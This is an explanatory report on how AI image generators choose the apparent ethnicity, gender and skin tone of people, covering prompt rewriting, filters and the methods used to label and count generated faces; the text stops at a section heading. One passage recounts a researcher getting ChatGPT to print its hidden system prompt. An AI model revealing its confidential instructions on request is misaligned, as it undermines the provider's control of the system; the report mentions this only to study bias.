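# How AI image and video generators depict people of different ethnicities, and how providers differ

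## How a generator decides what a person looks like

Image and video generators are AI systems that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a clip. The companies that train or offer them (the providers) include OpenAI, Google, xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs. Many prompts ask for a person without describing one, so the generator supplies a skin tone, an apparent ethnicity, a gender and an age. The mix of people that a product generates from such prompts is its default depiction. These traits are perceived attributes, meaning that a viewer or a classifier infers them from the image, since a generated figure has no real ancestry to check against.

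When a prompt doesn't specify a person's gender or ethnicity, a photographic image of their face still has to suggest them, because the skin must have some colour. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) sent the prompt "a doctor" fifty times each to Stable Diffusion XL, an open model from Stability AI, and OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Every doctor from Stable Diffusion XL was a man, while 82% of those from DALL·E 3 were women. Both results fit the prompt, which left gender open. About the only ways to avoid filling in such details are to hide the face or show no person. Both happened by accident in the same experiment, where most of the astronauts wore helmets that hid their faces and Stable Cascade, another Stability AI model, returned buildings for "an architect".

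Each product fills in the details of a person's appearance that the prompt leaves out. This can happen at several points, some inside the image model and some in the software around it.

### What the model learns

A generator learns from images paired with captions. If most pictures captioned "doctor" show white men, the model learns to associate the word with white men. The wording of the captions also has an effect. If caption writers mention ethnicity only when it seems unusual to them, the model associates "doctor" on its own with people whose ethnicity they didn't mention.

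Providers also change the data before training, sometimes with side effects. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on filtered data sometimes drew more men and fewer women than models trained on the original set. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this was probably because the filters targeted sexual imagery, in which women were overrepresented. For DALL·E 3, the company loosened the broad filters, relied more on narrow ones, and reported less bias against drawing women.

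Training leaves the model with a probability distribution over many possible doctors, some far likelier than others. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write the last step as

$$x = g(e, \epsilon)$$

where $e$ is a numerical encoding of the prompt, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $g$ is the image generator and $x$ is the picture. Fresh noise gives a different doctor each time, but if the distribution is lopsided, most draws still look alike. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3, left uncorrected, tended to draw people who appeared white, female and young, and could return very similar pictures for the same vague prompt.

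A trait the prompt gives to one person can also appear in another. In one OpenAI example, the prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a man with a guitar. Calling the man Asian tended to make the violinist Asian too, but calling him African did not affect her.

After the main training run, providers usually tune the model on smaller or more selective material. Meta trained its Emu model on 1.1 billion image-text pairs and then, as Hammad and Sowah recount, on a few thousand images chosen for their quality, a choice that also determined which faces were in that set. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o image generation*, the announcement of a 2025 model, describes training on online images and text, followed by "aggressive post-training". Outsiders can't easily tell how far such tuning shifts the ethnic mix, because Meta and OpenAI have not released the details of their datasets.

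### Prompt rewriting

A language model often expands or changes the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. This step, called prompt rewriting, is the best-documented way providers have deliberately changed who appears in the pictures.

In 2022, OpenAI announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* a technique "applied at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

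When a user asked ChatGPT for a picture with DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, GPT-4, the language model behind the chat, wrote a longer and more detailed prompt and passed it to the image model. In an early trial, pictures of people had come out mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting step to specify more diverse people. If the user's prompt left race and gender open, GPT-4 was meant to add them. OpenAI called this "grounding". The image model follows a detailed description more closely than a vague one, so the added words replace its own defaults.

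OpenAI scored several set-ups on how well their rewrites matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are only useful for comparing the set-ups with each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned instructions 64.0. Adding a second rewriting pass by a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1. OpenAI launched with the tuned instructions alone because the extra pass made the system slower and more complex.

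Rewriting could also go wrong. A prompt about tiny potato kings in a potato kingdom came back with a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman standing among the potato citizens. OpenAI conceded that its choices might not match the makeup of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region".

The instructions that steer a rewriter are normally hidden from users in a system prompt, a standing text that the provider places before the user's words. In December 2023 Derek Leben got ChatGPT to print its system prompt, and Conitzer and Leben published part of it in an essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. It required the model to specify a descent and a gender for each person, and to use "all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". Its examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. Read literally, that list counts white people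 twice and leaves out East Asians, so even a rule about equality depends on who chose the categories. A chatbot may not reproduce its instructions exactly, but this text fits OpenAI's own account well. A month later Conitzer found that the rule was gone, with obvious effects on the images.

Developers who used DALL·E 3 through its programming interface (API) could see the rewritten prompts because the API returned them. In *ChatGPT image bias*, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) recounts a developer's complaint from January 2024. The developer had asked for a child named Kate cooking with friends, and the rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern.

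Hammad and Sowah also found that the DALL·E 3 API rewrote prompts. It turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the API still rewrote it, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties. They tested 30 prompts, nearly all of them occupations, and generated 50 images for most. DALL·E 3 produced mostly women for 28 of the prompts. For "a CEO", 78% of its images showed women, compared with none of Stable Diffusion XL's.

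The paper attributes the female majorities to the rewriting, which is plausible, but its data do not settle the question. It quotes individual rewrites without counting how many specified a woman, and OpenAI had already reported that DALL·E 3 skewed toward women before any correction. The model's default and the rewriter may both have contributed. The paper also did not tally ethnicity, so its results cover only gender.

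Open models allow a cleaner test because researchers can remove the system prompt and see what changes. Park and colleagues did this with models that use a language model to process the prompt. For neutral prompts such as "A botanist", removing the default system prompt weakened the gender associations in the encoded text and sharply reduced the number of demographic words that appeared when the researchers decoded it back into language. Instructions written to improve picture quality can therefore add a gender that the user didn't request.

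The decoded text is less closely linked to the finished image. The two agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time, which is not much for an attribute like gender, where guessing would often be right. When Park and colleagues replaced the standard instructions with ones telling the language model to look for stereotyped assumptions in each prompt, the outputs became more balanced, so hidden instructions can evidently make outputs more balanced as well as less.

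### Refusals and blocked images

Some requests never produce a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that refuse a prompt before generation, and a monitoring model that checks the inputs and the finished image and can block either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, describes much the same arrangement. When a classifier flagged a picture as racy, DALL·E 3 could also redraw it, steering away from whatever had triggered the flag, and give the user the new version instead.

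These checks are meant to stop sexual, violent or deceptive content, but they could also alter the ethnic mix. If a classifier flags pictures of one group more often than another, that group will make up a smaller share of the pictures users see. Whether this happens in current products is unknown. Neither of the 2026 cards reports refusals by apparent ethnicity. The Images 2.5 card contains no demographic evaluation, though OpenAI has published demographic figures for earlier models.

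Anyone who counts generated images should therefore also record coverage, the share of requests that returned an image, because it can be low. When OpenAI ran DALL·E 3 on 500 prompts likely to produce public figures, ChatGPT refused 33.8% and the image component blocked another 29.0%.

### Current products and access routes

Public documentation confirms that prompt rewriting continues in 2026 but gives few details about what it changes. OpenAI offers developers two ways to use its image models. In the Responses API, a chat model handles the conversation and calls the image model as a tool. OpenAI's *Image generation*, the documentation for that tool, states that the chat model automatically revises the prompt and that developers can read the revised version in the "revised_prompt" field. A separate OpenAI guide, also titled *Image generation*, describes the Image API, where the developer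 names the image model directly.

xAI has a similar split. According to xAI's *Image Generation Tool*, the chatbot Grok writes the image prompt and returns it for inspection, while people who already have an exact prompt can call the image endpoint themselves.

Google lets users of its Imagen 3 and 4 models turn off the prompt rewriter, which is on by default, as Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* explains. The API shows the rewritten text only if the original prompt had fewer than 30 words. In Google's example, two images from one request have different rewrites, so the added details can vary from image to image. Google Cloud's *Turn the prompt rewriter off* describes the same default for the video model Veo 2. These pages do not cover the Gemini image models that Google's *Nano Banana image generation* lists as its current range. Black Forest Labs makes rewriting, which it calls prompt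 upsampling, a user setting in at least one model, as Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]* shows.

The OpenAI, xAI and Imagen pages on prompt rewriting don't mention ethnicity or gender, and their worked examples show animals. Neither these pages nor the example of DALL·E 3 establishes whether current rewriters add ethnic descent to descriptions of people. A developer can check by reading the revised prompts. Asking the chatbot why it drew someone a certain way is less reliable, because its explanation is also generated text.

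In newer systems, rewriting the prompt and drawing the image are also less separate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the language model. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt, and can search the web, before producing the picture.

An app and an API can share an image model and still give different results, because their system prompts, rewriting and filters may differ. OpenAI warned in 2023 that this could happen with DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and the API, and the dates of two observations suggest that it did. Conitzer found the descent rule missing from ChatGPT in January 2024, but the API was still specifying descents for doctors when Hammad and Sowah tested it. They ran their tests while Google had suspended Gemini's pictures of people, which means late February at the earliest.

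An app may also draw on information about the user. Hammad and Sowah used Meta's Emu through WhatsApp on reset phones. With a Pakistani phone number, 86% of the pictures of "a politician" contained a Pakistani flag, and with a Ghanaian number the flags were Ghanaian. Meta has not confirmed that it uses the country code, but little else about the accounts differed.

From outside, usually only the combined effect of these layers is visible. For an attribute $a$, such as one apparent ethnicity, and a user's prompt $u$:

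$$P(a \mid u) \propto \sum_r P(r \mid u, s)\; P(a \mid r)\; P(\text{shown} \mid a, r)$$

The first factor is the chance that the rewriter, under system prompt $s$, produces the rewritten prompt $r$. The second is the chance that the image model draws $a$ from that text, and the third is the chance that the picture passes the checks. Different values of these factors can give the same total. For example, one product might have no rewriter and a model that draws a white doctor 60% of the time. Another might have a model that does so 90% of the time, plus a rewriter that asks for a doctor who is not white in one out of three requests. The second product would also show a white doctor 60% of the time (two thirds of 90%), so a user could not tell the two apart by counting pictures.

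### Kinds of prompt, and why one image is not enough

How much these layers can affect the person's appearance depends on the prompt. An underspecified prompt, such as "a doctor", leaves demographic traits open and so reveals the default depiction. A proxy prompt, such as "Dr Nguyen" or "a doctor in Lagos", contains a cue to ethnicity without naming one, and so tests what the system associates with that cue. A fully specified prompt, such as "a Korean woman of about fifty who works as a doctor", tests whether the system follows instructions.

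These types of prompt overlap. An occupation is itself a cue, so "a doctor" is partly a proxy prompt. Naming one trait also leaves the others skewed. Park and colleagues compared prompts that gave only an occupation with prompts that added one demographic attribute, and found that the unspecified traits were more skewed when an attribute was added. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

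Because every picture involves random noise, and often a fresh rewrite as well, a single image says almost nothing about a default. Two products with identical habits, each drawing men and women equally often, would disagree on gender in half of all one-image comparisons. The remedy is resampling: running the same prompt many times and estimating the shares. For a true share $p$ and $n$ independent images, the standard error is

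$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

With $p$ at one half, fifty images, the number Hammad and Sowah used, give a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. Ten images, the number Park and colleagues generated for each prompt, give a margin of about 31 points, which is why they base their conclusions on averages over 1,024 prompts. In a chat product, each run also needs a new conversation, because otherwise the earlier requests and pictures become part of the input and the images are no longer independent.

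## How the people in generated images are labelled and counted

To count the people in generated images by group, a person or a program has to assign each face an ethnicity, gender or skin tone. Running the same prompt a thousand times reduces the sampling error in each group's share, but mistakes in labelling don't average out. A classifier that labels one in twenty women as men will make that mistake at the same rate however many images it processes.

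Because the labels record perceived attributes, there is no true answer to check them against. Researchers instead compare them with the labels that people give the same faces, or with the ethnicity that the prompt asked for. But people disagree, and some apparent labelling errors occur because the generator didn't follow the prompt. A generator may also draw a woman who is more clearly recognisable as Black when the prompt asks for "a Black woman" than when it asks only for a doctor. Tests on images with a requested ethnicity would then overstate how accurate the labels are when the prompt doesn't specify one.

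A program also has to find a face before it can label it. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), Wei, Gulati and colleagues generated portraits with eight open models and replaced every image in which their software detected no face. They rejected between 0.4% and 6.7% of each model's images overall, but 29.1% of the fearful portraits from the Chinese model Wan2.1. Several models tended to draw frightened people with their hands over their faces. The same step removed cartoon-style pictures. If a model hides or stylises the faces of one group more often than those of others, that group will be undercounted.

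### Human coders

Human judgement is the usual yardstick for automated methods, so it matters how far people agree with each other. Raw agreement can mislead when most images show one group. If two coders each labelled 90% of the pictures White at random, they would agree 82% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, 91% raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.5.

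In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) had two members of the research team label a random sample of 300 generated images. Their agreement was respectable, with a kappa of 0.786, but they still disagreed about a fair number of faces, even though they worked on the same project and used only a handful of categories.

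Wei and colleagues asked 19 volunteers for their first impression of the ethnicity of 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six ethnicities named in the prompts. The volunteers' answers matched the prompt for 97% of the Black faces, 96% of the Asian faces and 89% of the White faces. But they labelled Middle Eastern faces as Indian more often than as Middle Eastern, and Latino faces as Latino and as Middle Eastern about equally often.

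Part of the problem is that some models' Indian faces closely resembled Latino ones, as Wei and colleagues found when they inspected the images. The volunteers may also have contributed, because there were only 19 and they were recruited through personal contacts. People who grew up in Mexico City or Tehran might do better.

None of these labelling schemes has a category for mixed ancestry. A face that looks both Black and white has to go under one heading or into "other", so the tests give no error rate for faces of mixed ancestry.

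### Face classifiers

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so most large audits use software. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) divides the automated methods into classifiers that predict attributes, comparisons of numerical encodings, and models that caption a picture or answer questions about it. A face classifier typically finds the face, turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding, and uses that list to pick the most likely category.

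Two classifiers are especially common. FairFace is both a collection of face photographs, balanced across seven ethnic categories, and a classifier trained on them. DeepFace is a free software library with its own models for race, gender and age. The original paper, *FairFace* (2019), tested its classifier on three outside sets of real photographs. Its average accuracy on race differed greatly between groups:

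| Group | FairFace accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
| Latino | 24.7% |

DeepFace has a similar problem. *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, by the library's author, reports about 68% accuracy from training on the FairFace photographs. Adding a second dataset raised this to 72%, but only after Latino and Middle Eastern faces were moved into "Others".

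Generated faces can be easier to classify. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) prompted two open models for groups of people who all shared one ethnicity and gender, such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace's label matched the requested race for 95.7% of the 1,832 resulting faces, and DeepFace's for 87.7%. The match rate was 95.3% for CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares pictures with text. These are close to best-case figures, since the test used only four racial categories and left out Latino and Middle Eastern people.

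Wei and colleagues found lower accuracy for FairFace on faces with emotional expressions. It labelled faces as White 70% of the time when the prompt asked for a happy White person, 72% for an angry one and 80% for a disgusted one. FairFace almost never confused Asian and White faces in either direction that the paper reports as a concern for its results, so it must have given most of the mislabelled White faces a label other than Asian. The two tests used different generators and prompts, and the gap between their results suggests that an accuracy figure from one set of images may not apply to another.

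To see why some categories fail, Wei and colleagues measured how far apart the groups lie in FairFace's embeddings. For groups $i$ and $j$, they divided the distance between the groups' average faces by the typical spread within the groups:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{d(\mu_i, \mu_j)}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)}}$$

In FairFace's embeddings, White, Black and Asian faces were 5.96 to 7.02 units apart. Middle Eastern, Latino and Indian faces were only 0.11 to 0.48 apart, so these groups overlapped almost completely. Wei and colleagues conclude that no classifier could reliably separate them by looks alone. This slightly overstates what the distances show, because they mostly reflect FairFace's own difficulty in telling the groups apart, and the volunteers' confusion is better evidence.

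Auditors commonly merge the difficult categories, but they do so in different ways. Wei and colleagues put Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) puts Latino and Middle Eastern faces in the same class as White ones. Suppose a product draws 60 White people, 10 Latino, 10 Middle Eastern, 10 Black and 10 East Asian. The largest class would be 60% of the images under the first scheme and 80% under the second, even if every face were labelled correctly.

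Classifiers can also overcount a particular group. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) compared DeepFace with human labels on generated images. In four of six occupations, DeepFace's recall for White people (the share of White faces it found) exceeded its precision (the share of its White labels that were right), which means it counted too many White people. It also performed poorly on greyscale images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) used DeepFace to find that two commercial generators drew White people almost every time, and similar overcounting could inflate that share somewhat.

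Gender is usually easier to label, but a high average accuracy can hide bad failures. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested classifiers on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model. DeepFace labelled 68.7% of the "happy" women as women, but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. Its accuracy on men was at least 98.5% throughout. An audit that used DeepFace on images from gloomy prompts could therefore report a shortage of women caused by DeepFace's errors.

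Labelling errors matter less when the reported imbalance is large. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 images and found 76.4% men. One author checked 50 of the images by eye and agreed with the software on 48. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%. Even so, the finding that most of the images show men holds. If the images were evenly split, DeepFace would have had to label 53% of the women as men to reach 76.4%, and the check would have found about 13 errors instead of two. The same check could not rule out labelling errors as the explanation for a finding about a group that makes up 2% of the images.

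### Multimodal models as judges

Newer audits often label each picture with a multimodal model, a language model that accepts images. Mucher and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assign each person to exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other. On the 300 images that the two researchers had also labelled, the average agreement (kappa) between Gemini and a researcher was 0.715, not far below the 0.786 between the two researchers.

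Agreement was lower for the Hispanic category than overall. Among all three raters, it was only 0.463 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters. White was the competing label in 59% of the disagreements and Asian in 33%. Gemini tended to label people Hispanic when the researchers labelled them White, so it probably overcounts Hispanic people. The researchers also disagreed with each other about this category, so there was no firm human standard against which to judge Gemini's labels.

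Tests on real photographs show the same pattern. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the FairFace labels for 76.4% of the photographs with six categories and 68% with seven. GPT-4o is an old model, but *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested still performed poorly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces. That paper also cautions that the FairFace labels are annotators' impressions, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those annotators.

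AI judges can agree with human raters on one attribute and differ from them on another. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, with human raters on 500 portraits that AI models had edited. A score of 3 meant no change in skin tone, and higher scores meant lighter skin. Average scores for the three editing models ranged from 3.46 to 3.64 with the AI judges and from 3.18 to 3.22 with the human raters. Both sets of scores indicate lightening, but the AI judges' averages were roughly three times as far above 3. On changes in apparent race, the AI and human averages were close.

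### Measuring skin colour

Using skin tone seems to avoid the need for ethnic categories, because a program can measure colour directly. Auditors usually convert the measurements to a scale so that readers can interpret them.

The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, has six types and makes few distinctions among darker tones. The Monk Skin Tone scale, developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones from light (1) to dark (10) and covers darker skin better. *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) uses the Monk scale for a set of 32,000 labelled photographs. Skin tone is hard to judge from a photograph, so three annotators each picked at least two neighbouring tones, and the dataset records the spread of their answers instead of a single number.

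Balestri's study automates the measurement. It works in CIELAB, a colour space that describes each colour by its lightness ($L^*$), its position between green and red ($a^*$) and its position between blue and yellow ($b^*$). Equal distances in CIELAB correspond roughly to equal differences to the eye, which is not true of the red, green and blue (RGB) values in which image files usually store colour. The steps are as follows:

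1. The program evens out local contrast in the lightness channel. It then blends the result half and half with the original image, because the adjustment alone can exaggerate skin texture.
2. It corrects the colour of the light. Leaving out the face, it takes the brightest background pixels as white and shifts the whole image until they are neutral. Assuming that the whole picture averages to grey would wrongly cool down warm skin in a close portrait.
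3. It finds the largest face, straightens it and places 468 landmarks on it. From these it outlines the skin, extends the outline up over the forehead, and cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
4. It sorts the remaining pixels into four clusters of similar colour, using a standard method called k-means. Starting with the largest cluster, it adds clusters until they hold at least 36% of the pixels, and averages their colours in proportion to their size.
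5. It assigns the face to the nearest colour on the Monk scale, and does the same for Fitzpatrick and a third scale, PERLA.

In symbols, the last two steps are

$$c = \frac{\sum_k n_k c_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \text{tone} = \arg\min_j \Delta E(c, m_j)$$

where $c_k$ is the central colour of a chosen cluster, $n_k$ is its number of pixels, $m_j$ is the $j$th colour on the scale and $\Delta E$ is the distance between two colours. The two largest of four clusters always hold at least half of the pixels, so the 36% rule selects either one cluster or two. This keeps out small patches of glare and deep shadow.

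The paper describes $\Delta E$ inconsistently, as the straight-line distance in CIELAB in one passage and as CIEDE2000, a more complex formula, in another. A face that falls between two tones could be assigned to either, depending on which formula the program used.

The corrections help, but they can't recover a skin colour that the picture doesn't show. The white balance works only when the brightest part of the background is white, so it will miscorrect a portrait set against a sunset. Evening out the contrast also alters lightness, which the later steps measure. Balestri cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step. A one-step gap between two products may therefore come from differences in lighting.

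Make-up and lighting bias the measured skin tone differently for women and men. Women in Balestri's images often wore blush and warm contouring on the cheeks, which the mask does not exclude, and this makes their measured skin redder and darker. Men more often had flat, cool lighting, which makes theirs lighter. Women measured darker than men on average, and Balestri attributes at least part of that difference to styling. Balestri did not compare the measured tones with tones chosen by people, so the size of the remaining error is unknown.

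The error in labelling skin tone could be large, judging by a test of a simpler method. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from TikTok, tested averaging a face's skin pixels and picking the nearest Monk tone in RGB. Tones 5 and 6 take up much of that colour space, so the method assigns them to faces with other skin tones. On generated faces with human labels, the method reached a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.43, even when answers within one step counted as correct. Random guessing among the ten tones would be within one step up to 30% of the time.

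A classifier that Jin and colleagues trained on similar faces scored 0.90 on both measures. Balestri's method should do better than the RGB method because it corrects for lighting and uses CIELAB, but nobody has shown by how much.

Even a perfect skin-tone measurement would not reveal ethnicity, and Gustafson and colleagues warn against using one as a proxy for the other. Latino people, for example, can have almost any skin tone. Mucher and colleagues, who recorded lightness without converting it to a scale, found that the people Gemini labelled Black had an average $L^*$ of 31.5 in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and a lighter 50.1 in images from Google's Imagen 4 Fast. Counting ethnicities would miss that difference. Since skin tone alone could not distinguish a light-skinned Black person from a tanned white one, an audit of both ethnicity and skin tone has to measure each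 separately.

### Correcting the count

Labelling errors distort the counts of small groups most. Suppose that 2% of a product's images show members of a group. A classifier correctly labels 80% of those images, but also wrongly assigns 3% of all other images to the group. Out of 1,000 images, 20 show the group, and the classifier identifies 16 of them. It also wrongly adds about 29 of the other 980. The total is about 45 images, or 4.5%, which is more than double the true share, and nearly two thirds of those 45 are mislabelled.

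In general, if $p$ is the true share, $s$ is the share of members that the classifier finds and $f$ is the share of others that it wrongly adds, the reported share $q$ is

$$q = sp + f(1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

With the unrounded figure, this recovers the true share:

$$p = \frac{0.0454 - 0.03}{0.80 - 0.03} = 0.02$$

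The formula's accuracy depends on the error rates that go into it. If researchers estimate $f$ by checking 300 images of people outside the group and find 3% wrongly labelled, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The corrected share would be 4.4% with $f$ at the low end of that range (1.1%) and below zero with $f$ at the high end (4.9%). Measuring a rare group's share accurately requires either a much larger check or a person to look at every image the classifier flags and a sample of those it doesn't.

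With several groups, the same correction uses a table of error rates, $M$, in which each entry $M_{ij}$ is the chance that a face from group $j$ receives label $i$. The reported shares are $q = Mp$, where $p$ is the list of true shares, so $p = M^{-1}q$. This works well for groups that the labeller separates cleanly. But if Latino and Middle Eastern faces receive nearly the same mix of labels, two columns of the table are almost identical, and small errors in the data cause large errors in the corrected shares. Merging the two groups is then often the only workable choice.

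Comparisons between products are sturdier than the shares themselves, as long as the classifier makes the same errors on both. The reported gap between products A and B is

$$q_A - q_B = (s - f)(p_A - p_B)$$

so in the example, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7.7. The classifier shrinks the difference without reversing it. But the failures on "unhappy" women show that error rates can vary with the prompt, and they may vary with a product's style as well. If the classifier wrongly added 3% of other people in A's images and 6% in B's, two products that both drew the group 2% of the time would appear to draw it 4.5% and 7.5% of the time. To rule this out, auditors need to have people check a random sample from each product and each kind of prompt, and estimate the error rates separately for each.

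## Tests with prompts that say nothing about ethnicity

The simplest way to test a generator's default depiction is to ask for "a person" many times and count how often each ethnicity appears. Linguists call a general term like "person" unmarked because it adds no detail about who is meant. In principle an unmarked word covers everyone, but readers often picture one kind of person.

Older AI models showed the same pattern. As Balestri recounts, Wolfe and Caliskan found in 2022 that CLIP tended to label white and male faces simply "person" and to mention race or gender for everyone else. In 2023, Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" most resembled light-skinned Western men.

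### Four ways of asking for a person

Balestri's own test covered two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (also called Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Balestri ran each prompt 400 times on each model, producing 3,200 images, and used DeepFace to estimate the gender, ethnicity and age of every face.

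DeepFace labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT's as White. It labelled the rest of Gemini's as Latino (2.6%) or Middle Eastern (1.4%), and nobody in the 1,600 images as Black or Asian. By its labels, the rest of GPT's were mostly Black (2.4%), plus six Latino and six Asian people.

DeepFace tends to overcount White people, and OpenAI's published tests show a lower share of white subjects. But even if DeepFace recognised every white face and also labelled half of all other faces White, the true white shares would still be about 92% for Gemini and 94% for GPT.

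Gemini drew women 93.7% of the time, compared with 29.4% for GPT. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found DeepFace about 93% accurate on the gender of generated faces, so labelling errors are very unlikely to explain a gap of 64 points. The people GPT drew also looked older, with an average estimated age of 31.7, compared with 26.5 for Gemini.

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal:

| Prompt | Men, GPT | Men, Gemini | Average Monk tone, GPT | Average Monk tone, Gemini |
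|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% | 3.50 | 4.16 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% | 3.85 | 4.46 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% | 3.52 | 5.14 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% | 3.42 | 4.49 |

With "someone", GPT went from drawing mostly men to drawing mostly women. Each figure is based on 400 images, so its margin of error is at most five percentage points, and the change is too large to be due to chance. GPT's overall figure of 70.6% men is an average of four very different results, and would have been 85% if Balestri had left out "someone".

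"Someone" seems to have pushed both models toward women, although Balestri treats the reversal as peculiar to GPT and describes the effect of wording on Gemini as negligible. In the table, the four prompts fall in the same order for both models. Gemini drew 54 men for "a human being" and two for "someone". Its ratio of men to women fell by a factor of about 30 between those prompts, and GPT's fell by a factor of about 350. Only GPT started with enough men for the majority to flip.

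Why the word has this effect is unclear. Balestri suggests that GPT has learned to associate "someone" with women, but this explanation mostly restates the result. Prompt rewriting could also be responsible.

These prompts all asked for one person, and pictures of groups may differ. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) used prompts about software engineers and found that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 showed most groups with a mixture of skin tones.

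### Whether the test isolates the model

The differences between the Gemini and GPT pictures may come partly from the platforms Balestri used to run the models. Balestri attributes them to the models alone, arguing that both worked under identical conditions. The prompts, number of runs and resolution did match, but Balestri ran Gemini through Google Cloud and GPT through Microsoft's Azure, and left each platform's other settings at their defaults. Either platform might filter the results or rewrite a short prompt, and a rewrite of "someone, photorealistic" could add many details.

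Balestri therefore compared two products, each through one access route. The comparison is useful to a developer choosing between them, but it doesn't establish that the underlying image models differ, or that ChatGPT and the Gemini app would reproduce these results. To separate the effects of the model from those of the rest of the product, a tester would need to record any rewritten prompts and run the same model through a second route, such as OpenAI's own API.

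Balestri also speculates that Google may have overcorrected for an old male bias, while GPT may have stayed closer to its training data. The test cannot check either explanation, and there are reasons to doubt both. A company adjusting its model for diversity would be unlikely to correct gender so heavily and leave 96% of the people white. OpenAI had reported that the uncorrected DALL·E 3 leaned toward women, so a male majority is not an obvious sign that GPT stayed close to its training data.

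### Why Gemini's faces measured darker

Gemini's faces averaged 4.6 on the Monk scale and GPT's averaged 3.6. DeepFace still labelled almost the same share of both as White, which is possible because that label covers a range of complexions. For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's faces fell into Fitzpatrick types III and IV, the middle of that scale, compared with under 6% of GPT's.

Balestri attributes part of the gap to make-up, which makes women's skin measure darker, because Gemini drew far more women. Make-up is probably not the main cause, since GPT's faces didn't measure darker when a change of wording switched them from mostly men to mostly women. Between "a human being" and "someone", GPT's share of women rose from under 1% to 72.5%, while its average Monk tone went from 3.50 to 3.42, which is slightly lighter. Gemini's average tones for "a person" and "someone" were 0.65 steps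 apart, even though both prompts produced at least 99% women.

Make-up may still darken some faces, but most of the gap probably has another cause. Gemini may draw more tanned or olive-skinned people, or it may use warmer light.

DeepFace's labels also conflict with the colour measurements. DeepFace labelled 38 of GPT's faces Black, but only about four GPT images measured as Fitzpatrick type IV or darker, so at least 34 of the faces it labelled Black must have measured as type III or lighter. About 33 of Gemini's faces measured as type V or VI, the two darkest types, but DeepFace labelled none of them Black. Either DeepFace got many of these faces wrong or the colour correction distorted their skin. Balestri has published the images, so a reader could settle this by looking at about 70 of them.

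### The same prompt in open models

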